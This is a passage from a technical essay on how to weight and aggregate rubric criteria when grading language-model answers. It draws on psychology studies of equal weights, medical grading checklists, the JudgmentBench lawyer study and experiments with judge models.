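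The weights in the bicarbonate rubric (5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 3) are less uneven than 3 and 1. If its six criteria were uncorrelated and equally hard to meet, totals with equal weights would correlate 0.96 with totals under the original weights. Yet the long answer that never gave a safe dose scored higher under both weightings, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. When changing the weights barely changes the totals, there is a limit to both the harm wrong weights can do and the improvement better ones can bring.

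### When fitted weights do worse

So far the true weights have been known, but in practice someone has to estimate them, usually by regression on a sample of cases. Wainer argues that such weights predict new cases less well than old ones because regression fits some of the noise in the sample and because a few unusual cases can change the weights a lot. Equal weights don't come from the sample, so neither problem affects them. *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018), a post on the blog Minimally Sufficient, describes this as the usual trade-off between bias and variance, because fitted weights are right on average but vary from sample to sample, while equal weights have a fixed error.

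A rough formula shows which error is larger. Let $R^2$ be the share of the outcome's variance that the best weights explain and $R^2_{eq}$ the share that equal weights explain. With a reasonably large sample of $n$ cases, fitting the weights costs about $(k-1)(1-R^2)/n$ in explained variance on new cases. Regression therefore overtakes equal weights at about

$$n^* = \frac{(k-1)(1-R^2)}{R^2 - R^2_{eq}}$$

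With ten cues, if the best weights explain 40% of the variance and equal weights explain 32%, regression needs about 70 cases, or 7 per cue, to predict new cases as well as equal weights do. If the figures are 20% and 19%, it needs 720, or 72 per cue. Noisy outcomes and nearly equal true weights both favour equal weights.

This sensitivity helps explain why published rules of thumb disagree. Dawes asked for 15 or 20 cases per cue before trusting regression. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, ran prediction contests on real and synthetic data and required more than 100 cases per cue, unless the error is unusually small for social science. *Simpler Isn't Better* partly replicated their simulations with a narrower range of parameters, which its abstract calls very plausible for social science. It recommends ordinary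 regression in all but rare cases.

Ayres's master's thesis, *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights* (2020), reviews older simulations in which regression began to outperform equal weights at 120 or 200 cases in total. In one by Claudy, with samples of 20, equal weights did best in 16 of 18 artificial populations. Ayres then tested four cues with samples of 150 and 200, and regression won in 16 of 20 conditions. Equal weights won the other four by small margins, all in populations where each cue predicted the outcome equally well. In one of these, equal weights explained 18.9% of the variance on new cases, against 17.4% for regression.

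One of regression's largest wins over equal weights in this simulation came in a population where two cues correlated 0.5 with the outcome, two correlated 0.1, and every pair of cues correlated 0.3. Weights fitted to 150 cases explained 41% of the variance, and equal weights explained 19%. The best weights for this population are about 0.44 for each strong cue and −0.13 for each weak one. A rubric writer who looked at the weak cues one at a time would give them positive weights, so they would count in the wrong direction.

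A rubric written for a single prompt seldom comes with the data needed to fit its weights by regression, which would be dozens or hundreds of answers to that prompt, each with a trusted overall rating. The practical alternative to equal weights is usually a person's or a model's guess about each criterion's importance. A guess has no sampling error, but it can be wrong, and the formula for $c$ then gives how much harm the error does.

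### Separating knowledge, consistency and patterns

The lens model, which the meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth used to compare judges with models of them, applies the same mathematics to a judge. It begins with two regressions on the same cues, which *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* writes as

$$Y_e = \sum_j \beta_{e,j}X_j + \epsilon_e, \qquad Y_i = \sum_j \beta_{i,j}X_j + \epsilon_i$$

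The outcome $Y_e$ and the judgment $Y_i$ each split into a weighted sum of the cues and a remainder that is uncorrelated with every cue. The judge's accuracy $r_a$ can therefore come only from correlation between the weighted sums, which gives the first term of the lens model equation, $G R_e R_s$, and correlation between the remainders, which gives the second, $C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$. As before, $R_e$ and $R_s$ measure how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome and the judgments, respectively, and $C$ reflects useful knowledge that such a sum doesn't capture.

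$G$ is the correlation between the two weighted sums, which is the same quantity as $c$ above with the judge's weights as the $v_i$. It is a lenient measure of the judge's knowledge of the cues, because a judge with poor weights can still have a high $G$ when the cues correlate positively.

Suppose $R_e$ is 0.8 and the two cues are uncorrelated, with true weights of 3 and 1. A formula with equal weights has a $G$ of 0.89 and perfect consistency, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.89 = 0.72. A judge who knows the right weights but has an $R_s$ of 0.8 and no other useful knowledge has an accuracy of 0.64. This judge would need a $C$ of about 0.21 to match the formula. The same comparison applies to a judge model that combines the criteria itself.

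$R_s$ is an imperfect measure of consistency, because it also falls when a judge reliably uses a pattern that no weighted sum can express. Asking for the same judgment twice helps separate inconsistency from reliable use of such a pattern. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* used this method and found that nurses assessed risk less accurately for physically simulated patients than for cases on paper. Their repeated judgments were equally consistent in both settings, but $G$ was lower for the simulated patients. The nurses were weighting the signs and symptoms less well, so replacing them with a model of their own judgments would have kept the poorer weights.

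*Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the lens model to language models, testing whether they give cues the same direction and weight as the organizations that use them. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites evidence that patterns usually explain only a small part of the variation in human judgments, and that language models often label data more consistently than people do. If judge models are also more consistent when they score answers, a formula has less inconsistency to remove, and the human studies overstate its likely advantage. However, a judge model that gives the same answer the same score twice may still apply different weights to different answers, which a fixed sum prevents.

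### Choosing among good options

McClelland accepted the theorems about equal weights but argued that people were applying them to the wrong task. A graduate school doesn't need a formula to choose between an applicant with high test scores and high grades and one who is low on both. The choice is hard when one applicant has higher scores and the other has higher grades. Once a committee drops every applicant whom another equals or beats on every cue, choosing among the rest involves trade-offs. Cues that correlate positively across all applicants may correlate strongly negatively among those who remain.

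McClelland estimated that in typical problems with two attributes, the correlation between the attributes among these remaining options lies between −0.7 and −1. At −0.93, with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights account for only about 12% of the variance in true value. Ignoring the less important attribute would work better, as it would at this correlation whenever the more important attribute's true weight is above 0.58.

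A low correlation doesn't always mean a bad choice. McClelland also calculated how much value a decision-maker loses by picking the option that ranks first under equal weights. When the options lie along a quarter circle, which represents a moderate trade-off, and the best option is (0.95, 0.32), a decision-maker using equal weights picks the compromise (0.71, 0.71) and still gets 90% of the achievable value. Reversing the weights yields only 60%.

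McClelland's analysis casts some doubt on Dawes's presentation of the Denver ammunition case as a success for equal weights. The two attributes McClelland used, a bullet's power to stop a person from firing back and its low risk of killing them, correlated at −0.98. Only three of the 80 bullets could rank first under any pair of positive weights. If stopping power deserved a weight of 0.7, equal weights would pick a compromise bullet with 65% of the best bullet's value. Whether equal weights were a good choice therefore depends on how much each attribute should count, which the policymakers couldn't settle.

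Stillwell and Edwards describe a simulation by David Seaver that separates the two tasks. The simulation used 1,000 options with five attributes, whose true weights were very uneven at 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. Scores based on equal weights correlated 0.75 with the true values across all the options, but 0.51 across the 100 that no other option dominated. Weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which were much flatter but in the right order, raised those correlations to 0.97 and 0.96. Weights in the right order were enough to nearly match the true values, which suggests that labels such as Essential, Important and Optional may matter more than the exact numbers attached to them.

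GRPO falls between prediction and choice because it reinforces every answer that scores above its group's average, not just the best one. How well equal weights work for GRPO depends on how the criteria correlate across the answers to one prompt. The correlations will be positive if some answers are careful and others careless, because the careful ones will meet more criteria of every kind. They may be negative if all the answers are competent and differ mainly in what they leave out to save space.

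### What a rubric would need

Wainer advised practitioners to orient every cue so that higher values predict a higher outcome, drop the doubtful cues, standardize the rest and add them up. Together with the warnings about trade-offs, this advice implies five conditions for using equal weights, which a rubric may or may not meet.

The cues must be relevant, because adding a weak cue at full weight can make a formula less accurate. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) shows this for hiring tests. If one cue correlates 0.5 with the outcome and a second cue, uncorrelated with the first, correlates 0.1, their equally weighted sum correlates only 0.42. Each item in a rubric would therefore need to track quality strongly enough to improve the total, and an author who pads the list to reach a target length can make the total less accurate. The second cue must be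 more predictive when the two overlap. If they correlate at 0.5 with each other, the second must be at least 73% as predictive as the first to improve the sum.

The direction of each item's effect must be known. Whoever writes a rubric has to be sure that meeting an item makes an answer better, given everything else on the list. If other items already reward the important warnings, for example, "Mentions possible side effects" may add mostly clutter, even though it looks safely positive on its own. The weak cues in Ayres's simulation had this problem.

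Equally weighted variables must be on a common scale. Dawes calls it nonsensical to add test scores to grade averages without standardizing them first. Yes-or-no criteria all run from 0 to 1, but their standard deviations still differ. A criterion that a share $p$ of answers meets has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.50 if half the answers meet it and 0.22 if 95% do. With equal points, the first criterion therefore has more than twice the influence of the second on how answers rank. GRPO doesn't correct this, because it standardizes the total and not the separate criteria.

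Different pass rates also cap the correlation between two items, at 0.23 in this example, so we can't assume that rubric items have the strong positive correlations Wilks's result relies on. To match the psychologists' equal weights, a rubric would need items of similar difficulty or a formula that divides each verdict by its standard deviation. With that formula, however, failing the easy item would lower the score 2.3 times as much as failing the hard one. If the points are meant to express how much each requirement matters, the rubric's author may prefer to keep them unchanged, but equal points are then a judgment about value that the theorems don't justify.

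More of each cue must be better, whatever the values of the other cues. Quantities with an ideal middle value are easy to handle because, as Stillwell and Edwards note, one can rescale them to measure desirability. A rubric does this when it rewards doses near 150 mEq instead of giving more credit for larger doses. Dependence between items is harder to handle. In the bicarbonate rubric, the author would have to merge the calculation and the advice on partial correction into a single item, such as "calculates the full deficit and says not to correct it all in the first four hours", and do the same for every other pair that interacts.

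Finally, the cues must not be negatively correlated. In a rubric, this means that answers that meet one item must be no more likely to fail the others, a condition that items on completeness and brevity will often violate. Developers can check this by sampling many answers to the same prompt and correlating the verdicts on each item. The results apply only to the policy that wrote those answers, since training can change the correlations.

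## When experts grade work: checklists against overall ratings

Scoring a language model's answer is more like marking an exam than forecasting whether a prisoner will reoffend. Usually no later outcome shows whether the score was right. The grader can also read the whole piece of work, while many experts in the forecasting studies had little more than a row of numbers. A grader may notice a fact that isn't on any checklist, or see that two parts of the work don't fit together. If overall judgment has an advantage over adding up criteria, it should appear in grading.

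### Broken legs and other patterns

Meehl gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. A formula may give a regular filmgoer a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, even though he has a broken leg that will keep him at home. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare for anyone to have included one.

Adding the fact to the list might not be enough, because if "has two working legs" were one item in a weighted sum, a free evening and a love of films could still outweigh a broken leg. The broken leg has to cancel the other items. An invented court case in a legal brief has a similar effect, because the reader can no longer trust the rest of the brief, however well organized it is.

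Meehl had described a subtler problem in 1950, under the name "configural scoring". Suppose patients with one diagnosis always answer two true-or-false questions alike, half of them saying "true" to both and half "false" to both, while patients with another diagnosis always give one answer of each kind, in either order equally often. Half of each group says "true" to each question, so neither question on its own helps with the diagnosis, and any weighted sum of the two has a correlation of zero with it. Yet the two answers together identify the diagnosis perfectly. With the answers coded as 1 and 0, a formula can use the pattern only if someone adds a product term:

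$$y = 1 - x_1 - x_2 + 2x_1x_2$$

This equals 1 when the answers match and 0 when they differ. A contract, for example, can both define and use a special term or do neither, but doing only one is a drafting error. A rubric that gave one point for defining the term and another for using it would score a contract with this error above one that leaves the term out.

Meehl expected real clinical data to contain many such patterns, especially in score profiles from the MMPI personality questionnaire. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, quotes Meehl's view that adding up single scales should be "a very poor substitute for a configural approach". Goldberg had tested this in 1965 on the 861 psychiatric patients who also appear in Dawes's diagnosis comparison. His formula gave equal weight to five of the eleven scales, adding two associated with psychosis and one that measures defensiveness,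 and subtracting two associated with neurosis.

The formula's correlation with the patients' diagnoses was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 29 clinicians. The best possible weights in Dawes's table did only slightly better, at 0.46, while equal weights on all eleven scales reached only 0.34, so choosing the right five scales made a large difference. None of the configural rules that clinicians commonly used did better than the formula, alone or in combination. *The search for configural relationships in personality assessment* (Gray, 2013) reprints a summary of ten years of further attempts, including Bayesian techniques, profile typologies and the perceptron, an early neural network. None of them improved on a simple linear function when researchers tested them on new cases.

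A useful pattern did turn up later. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, worked backwards from the clinicians' judgments to the rules they seemed to be using, and then tested whether those rules predicted the diagnoses. One rule used the scatter among the psychotic scales, which measures how far the scores $X_k$ lie from their mean:

$$S = \sqrt{\sum_k (X_k - \bar{X})^2}$$

Another rule did the same for the neurotic scales. Scatter mattered because a single strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, so one very high score could mean more than several moderate ones. Adding both rules to the five scales raised the correlation on new cases from 0.44 to 0.46. When Ganzach swapped the samples used for fitting and testing, it rose from 0.41 to 0.45. The clinicians who relied most on psychotic scatter also had the most accuracy that a weighted sum can't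 capture, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained by considering scatter.

Averaging several judges can remove much of that inconsistency without discarding what they know about patterns. When Goldberg averaged the judgments of all 29 clinicians for each patient, their accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.35. A linear model of the averaged judgments did slightly worse, at 0.33. A developer could likewise average several overall scores from a judge model instead of using a formula. This would remove only the errors that differ between scores, and repeated scores from one model may share more errors than the judgments of 29 clinicians do.

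### Examinations in practical medicine

Examiners of practical medical skills use both checklists and global rating scales. According to *Measuring competence in central venous catheterization*, a review of one such skill, a checklist records whether the trainee performed each observable action on a list. With a global rating scale, the examiner gives a numbered rating to the overall impression or to individual aspects of the performance.

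One of the less favourable results for checklists comes from an emergency care course. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared a case-specific checklist, a nine-item competency scale and a global performance scale across 144 assessments. The checklist was the least reliable of the three. It correlated only 0.19 with the global scale, and its correlation of 0.14 with a written knowledge test was not statistically significant. The global scale correlated 0.27 with the knowledge test and the competency scale 0.24, and the two scales correlated 0.85 with each other.

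The competency scale's nine separate ratings also break the judgment into parts, so the checklist's poor result is evidence against a list of specific actions, not against every kind of decomposition. But the other two scales may correlate highly because a halo effect shaped all nine ratings, in which case the competency scale would add little to a single overall score.

*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound and found that a checklist and a global rating could both distinguish between levels of expertise, but the checklist was more reliable. Earlier comparisons had suggested that experts' global ratings were better at measuring growing competence. The study attributes the difference to its checklist's five-point scale, since most earlier checklists allowed only a yes or no. The task was also unusually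 uniform, because the physicians all scanned the same healthy person under standard conditions. In a clinic, where patients and problems vary, the quicker global rating would let examiners cover more cases and use more raters, which also improves reliability.

Routine procedures suit checklists even better. In *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing*, observers used 22 items to grade how people washed and put on gowns and gloves before surgery. Their agreement on the total score was 0.99 out of 1, and the scores separated novices from more experienced staff. The analysis of individual items left out those for the right and left gloves because every participant had put on both. Under GRPO, a criterion that every answer in a group meets is equally uninformative.

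Experts may do relatively badly on yes-or-no checklists because they take justified shortcuts. A doctor who recognizes a condition after three questions has no reason to ask the other ten. If each question earns a point, a student who asks all thirteen scores higher, even if the student misses the diagnosis. There are few such shortcuts in surgical scrubbing.

### Essays and scientific work

Teachers call the two methods analytic and holistic marking. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) criticizes the common practice of fixing the criteria before anyone has read the students' work. In a keynote lecture, Sadler argued that analytic marking dominates many areas of education despite weak theoretical support, and often produces unsound judgments. In holistic marking, as Sadler described it in the lecture, the marker first judges the work as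 a whole and then explains that judgment, which the criteria can help explain but do not determine.

Studies of agreement between markers don't settle the dispute. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on rubrics and on comparative judgment, in which a marker reads two pieces of work and picks the better one. Both methods can produce high agreement, but markers may agree because they recognize good writing or because they all respond to length or other surface features. The paper also cites evidence of halo effects in rubric marking, where a marker's overall impression influences the score on each criterion. To the extent that this happens, the rubric total is partly a holistic grade.

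Funding agencies choose between the same methods when they evaluate research proposals. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) reports that the US National Institutes of Health refused to replace overall ratings with "disaggregated" ones, in which reviewers rate each aspect separately. The agency objected that no study had compared the two on scientific material. This was reasonable, because a method that works for predicting students' grades may not work for judging a research proposal. The same objection applies to using the psychologists' results to design rewards for legal or medical writing.

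### JudgmentBench

Yang and colleagues ran such a comparison with practicing lawyers. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Fourteen concerned litigation and sixteen involved work on business transactions, such as revising a clause in a client's favour. Legal experts had already written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. The rubrics gave points for structure, style and substance, and deducted them for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

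To test the two methods, the researchers needed answers whose quality they knew without using either one. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", by changing the part of its instructions that set the level for six qualities, including analytical depth, completeness and nuance. Claude wrote 50 answers for each task at each level. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic, and a model asked to pick the better of two answers from neighbouring levels chose the higher-level one about two-thirds of the time.

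The 51 lawyers who took part had a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task, so nobody used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences.

In the table, the win rate is the share of pairs in which a method favoured the answer from the higher level. Tied rubric scores count as half a win, so guessing would give 50%. The rank correlation measures how closely the order of the three levels, based on all the judgments on a task pooled together, matches the intended order.

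| Grader and measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, win rate | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Lawyers, mean rank correlation | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Lawyers, median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| GPT-5.4, win rate | 42.7% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4, mean rank correlation | −0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, win rate | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, win rate | 44.6% | 85.2% |
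| Claude Opus 4.8, win rate | 46.5% | 89.0% |

The lawyers recovered the intended order better with comparisons than with rubric scores, and comparing took them less than half as long. All eight model graders that Yang and colleagues tested also had a higher win rate when comparing.

The rank correlations exaggerate the difference in accuracy between individual judgments. Between 11 and 23 lawyers compared each pair of levels on a task. If 17 lawyers make independent errors, their majority is right about 93% of the time when each lawyer is right 67% of the time, but only about 64% of the time when each is right 54% of the time. Pooling can therefore widen a gap of 13 percentage points to about 29. The correlation of 0.91 reflects the pooled judgments of a panel, and a single lawyer's preference was still wrong a third of the time.

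### Why the rubrics did badly

Most rubric items did not distinguish between the levels. In about three-quarters of comparisons on individual positive criteria, the better and worse answers got the same number of points. Between excellent and intermediate answers, the excellent one got more points in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. The rubrics may have measured the wrong things. Harvey explained the purpose of 84 items from five rubrics, and 80% of the items corresponded to the six qualities that Claude's instructions had varied. Most of those were about completeness, so an answer with better judgment or more nuance would have earned few extra points.

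Deductions caused a separate problem for GPT-5.4. On average, it gave excellent answers more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4), but it also deducted more from them (3.0 against 1.9), so their total was slightly lower. GPT-5.4 had instructions to count every occurrence of a fault, and longer answers have more places to find one. Without the deductions, excellent answers had a higher average score than intermediate ones on 83% of the tasks, up from 37%. Removing deductions from the lawyers' scores raised the figure only from 57% to 63%.

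Length complicates the result for comparisons even more. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, and excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. A program that always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order more often than any lawyer or model in the study, so the Claude models' win rates of 85% and 89% are hard to interpret.

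Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by having Claude write new, longer versions of the weaker answers. If the original had been 400 words shorter than the excellent answer, the new one was about 400 words longer. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons with these versions. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. A simple model separates the advantage due to length, $L$, from the rest, $Q$:

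$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$, so about 66% of the original advantage over guessing was associated with length. The estimate for $Q$ is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 13.2 points. Length may also partly reflect quality, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the new versions may have improved on the old ones in substance.

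Under the model, comparisons would have a win rate of 57.0% if both answers were the same length. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, but the rubric figure comes from answers whose length and quality were correlated. The lawyers didn't score the new versions with the rubrics, so we can't tell from this experiment which method would do better on answers of equal length.

### Comparing answers and judging them whole

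The lawyers who compared answers saw two at once, had no list of criteria and formed an overall view. Those who used rubrics scored one answer at a time against a list, and a formula added the points. JudgmentBench therefore can't show that holistic judgment alone caused the difference. The table shows which combinations of these features the grading studies cover.

| What the grader does | One piece of work at a time | Two side by side |
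|---|---|---|
| Judges the whole | Global ratings in medical examinations | Comparisons in JudgmentBench |
| Judges by criteria | Medical checklists, rubrics in JudgmentBench | Not covered |

The medical examinations are a cleaner test of checklists against overall judgment, because the examiners graded one performance at a time with both methods. The results were mixed. Side-by-side comparison may have its own advantage, since people tend to distinguish between two things more reliably than they rate one alone, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927.

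The most senior lawyers benefited least from comparisons. Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience had a win rate of 55.7% with comparisons and 50.6% with rubrics, while those with 4 to 7 years had win rates of 74.3% and 55.5%. If comparisons worked mainly because they let lawyers use expertise that no rubric could express, the most senior lawyers should have benefited most. The pattern fits the idea that comparing is an easier task, although junior lawyers may also have been more impressed by length.

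Having a third group of lawyers give each answer a single overall score from 1 to 10 would distinguish between the explanations. If their scores recovered the order as well as the comparisons did, the comparisons' advantage over the rubrics would come from judging each answer as a whole. If their scores did no better than the rubrics, most of the advantage would come from seeing two answers together.

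If the benefit comes from seeing two answers together, DPO can use such comparisons directly, but under GRPO, comparing every pair becomes a lot of work in large groups. Three answers require three comparisons or three rubric scores, while the 64 answers in a *DeepSeekMath* group would require 2,016 comparisons but only 64 rubric scores. At the lawyers' median speeds, comparing every pair is faster than scoring each answer with a rubric only in groups of five or fewer. A developer could compare each answer with a few others, but the ranking would be less certain.

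### Which work suits which method

Checklists work best when competent people do a task in much the same way and an observer can see whether each step happened. Surgical scrubbing meets both conditions, and so do parts of professional writing, such as giving the correct filing deadline. Overall judgment is more useful when good work can take many forms, because a list written in advance will leave out some of its merits. Even within law, the rubrics' rank correlation with the intended order was 0.43 for litigation tasks and −0.09 for transactional ones. Each group had few tasks, so this only weakly suggests that the kind of work matters.

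For the many tasks between these extremes, the medical studies suggest grading broad qualities on a scale instead of ticking off specific actions. This keeps some of the diagnostic value of separate criteria and gives credit to an expert who reaches the goal by an unusual route. It also gives the grader more discretion, which leaves more room for a halo effect.

Adding up scores on separate criteria also works poorly when one very strong or very weak part decides the outcome. Ganzach notes that a football player may succeed because of one outstanding skill, while a runner on an obstacle course may fail because of their weakest one. Medical advice can resemble the obstacle course, since one dangerous dose can make an otherwise good answer fail. A rubric can include a rule that caps the score for dangers known in advance, but catching an unforeseen danger requires someone who reads the whole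 answer and can overrule the total.

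## Tests of model judges on fixed answers

A judge model can grade the same answers many times under different instructions, so researchers can compare grading methods without training a policy. JudgmentBench did this with eight models, but its judges read two answers at once when they had no rubric and one at a time when they had one. Other experiments change fewer things between conditions. Most of them compare rubric-free judgment with implicit aggregation, where the judge has criteria but still gives the overall verdict itself. Far fewer replace that verdict with a formula.

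### Giving the judge a list of criteria

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a rubric helps judges of different sizes. They took 3,027 HealthBench prompts with answers that clinicians had approved, and had OpenAI's o3 write a worse version of each answer. After a manual check that the new versions were worse, judges rated both answers from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric for the prompt. A judge was right if it gave the approved answer the higher rating.

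The rubric raised accuracy for every judge, and the smaller judges gained most. The test used no formula, so the gain came from the criteria. But the test probably favoured the rubric, because the model that wrote the rubrics had seen a reference answer, most likely the same approved answer that the judges were supposed to prefer. Rubrics written without a reference also helped, but less. The test probably also favoured the rubric because half of the example strategies in o3's instructions involved removing something, such as a warning or a dose, and a checklist is well suited to finding what is missing.

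Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) found less consistent gains when they tested checklists on general tasks in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways, for example with more items, with fewer, or taking the expected answer into account. The eight judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With a checklist, a judge marked each item yes, no or not applicable and then gave its own overall verdict. Without one, it explained its reasons before giving a verdict. This again compares rubric-free judgment with implicit aggregation, but here the judge has to answer every item before combining its answers.

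Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using checklists selectively. A judge first evaluated each case ten times without a checklist, and got the checklist only if its verdicts varied by at least a set amount. They tested this on 885 pairs of answers from LLMBar, a benchmark whose human annotators agree more than 90% of the time. Selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B accounted for 12 of the 20, and four judges had none.

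On InFoBench, a set of 250 answers that experts had rated from 1 to 5, using checklists selectively made no significant difference in any combination. Every judge got both its best and its worst results with a checklist, so a checklist could help or hurt depending on how GPT-4o had written it. The experts' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

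To find out which items helped, Furuhashi and colleagues removed them one at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. In checklists that had moved the judge's scores away from the human scores, removing an item moved them back about 40% of the time. This figure counts any change, and most were tiny, so chance could explain many of them. On inspection, more than 85% of the items that did the most harm were reasonable things to ask of the answer. Furuhashi and colleagues suspect that the human raters were inconsistent. Another possibility is that the judge gave too much weight to valid but minor items, which is hard to detect when the judge combines the items itself.

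### What the judge takes apart

A judge can also split up the candidate answer or the reference answer it should match. Zhang (2026) compared these approaches in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. The judge reads a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the reference supports the candidate fully, partially or not at all. A candidate that is correct but omits part of the reference counts as partially supported.

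Zhang wrote four sets of judge instructions with a similar level of detail. In the answer-side design, the judge breaks the candidate answer into single claims and checks each one against the reference. In the reference-side design, it breaks the reference into claims and checks whether the candidate answer covers each one. In the two-sided design, it does both. In the holistic design, it considers correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and robustness to style without listing claims.

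In all four designs, the judge itself produces the label, so none uses explicit aggregation. The holistic design uses implicit aggregation with a short, generic rubric, and the other three change what the judge writes before it gives the label.

The test used 200 questions from each of three data sets, with two candidate answers per question. One candidate was always an exact copy of the reference. For TruthfulQA, the other was a wrong answer that the reference doesn't support, typically a common misconception. ASQA has ambiguous questions with a different answer for each reading, and QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists. For these two data sets, the other candidate contained only the first half of the answers, which made it partially supported. The table gives the percentage of labels that each judge got right.

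| Data set and design | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, answer-side | 97.5 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 97.5 |
| TruthfulQA, holistic | 97.0 | 96.8 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| TruthfulQA, reference-side | 98.5 | 97.3 | 95.5 | – |
| TruthfulQA, two-sided | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.8 | – |
| ASQA, answer-side | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| ASQA, holistic | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 81.0 |
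| ASQA, reference-side | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 | – |
| ASQA, two-sided | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 | – |
| QAMPARI, answer-side | 97.5 | 92.8 | 95.3 | 96.3 |
| QAMPARI, holistic | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| QAMPARI, reference-side | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.8 | – |
| QAMPARI, two-sided | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.3 | – |

On ASQA, the holistic design scored 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points higher than the answer-side design and used fewer tokens. The reference-side design scored another 12.5 to 21.3 points higher than the holistic one but used 28–29% more tokens. A judge that called every candidate supported would score 50%, so GPT-4.1's 56.5% with the answer-side design is poor. With that design, GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the half-answers as partial, compared with 46.5% with the holistic design and 87% with the reference-side one.

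One of Zhang's examples, which asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started, shows why. According to the reference, construction started on 28 July 1923, but work on the arch didn't begin until 26 October 1928. The candidate gives only the 1923 date. Claude Opus 4.6 called the candidate supported with the answer-side design and partially supported with the holistic and reference-side designs. The answer-side list contains only the candidate's own claims, which are all true, so it has no entry for the missing claim about the arch.

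The holistic instructions mention completeness and the main answer-side instructions don't, so Zhang also tried an answer-side version that explicitly asked for it. On 50 ASQA candidates, Opus scored 78% with either answer-side version and 88% to 94% with three holistic versions. Zhang also gave the judge the holistic instructions but required it to fill in the answer-side lists of claims. This lowered accuracy from 88% to 80% for Opus and from 72% to 62% for GPT-4.1. Listing the answer's claims may by itself draw a judge's attention away from omissions.

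The two-sided design did worse on ASQA than the reference-side one, although it also asked the judge to list what was missing. The judge may have left omissions off the list, or listed them and then given them too little weight. Zhang scored only the final label, so the accuracy figures can't show which happened. Applying a fixed rule to the same lists, such as "any missing claim makes the candidate partially supported", would help show this. It would also allow a comparison between the rule's labels and the judge's.

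The answer-side design did better on TruthfulQA, where it matched or beat the holistic design for every judge. The difference was statistically significant only for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet. A misconception contradicts the reference, so a judge can catch it by checking only the claims the answer makes.

The order also depends on how strict the labels are. Zhang labeled 60 candidates by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all of them ASQA half-answers that Zhang considered fully supported. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment, as the question asked, but not the date Congress passed it. By Zhang's labels, the answer-side design got 54 or 55 of the 60 right, the holistic one 52 or 53, and the reference-side one 50 to 52. This reverses the order found with the constructed labels, though the differences are tiny and the labels come from one person. The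 reference-side design penalizes a missing detail even when the question didn't ask for it.

Most checklist rewards resemble the reference-side design. *Rubrics as Rewards*, for example, based its items on a reference answer. Zhang's results suggest that such a reward will catch omissions well but will mark down good answers that leave out incidental details. A rubric may also miss a false statement that its author didn't foresee, which an answer-side check could catch. The reference-side design did well on TruthfulQA because an answer that states a misconception also fails to cover the reference. None of the three data sets includes an answer that covers the whole reference and then adds an invented claim.

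### How much of a verdict a weighted sum reproduces

Psychologists compared experts with linear models fitted to the experts' own judgments. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, did much the same with judge models. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources and had 21 judges choose the better answer in each pair. In separate calls, the judges also decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, verbosity and factual accuracy. A logistic regression then predicted each judge's choices from its attribute comparisons:

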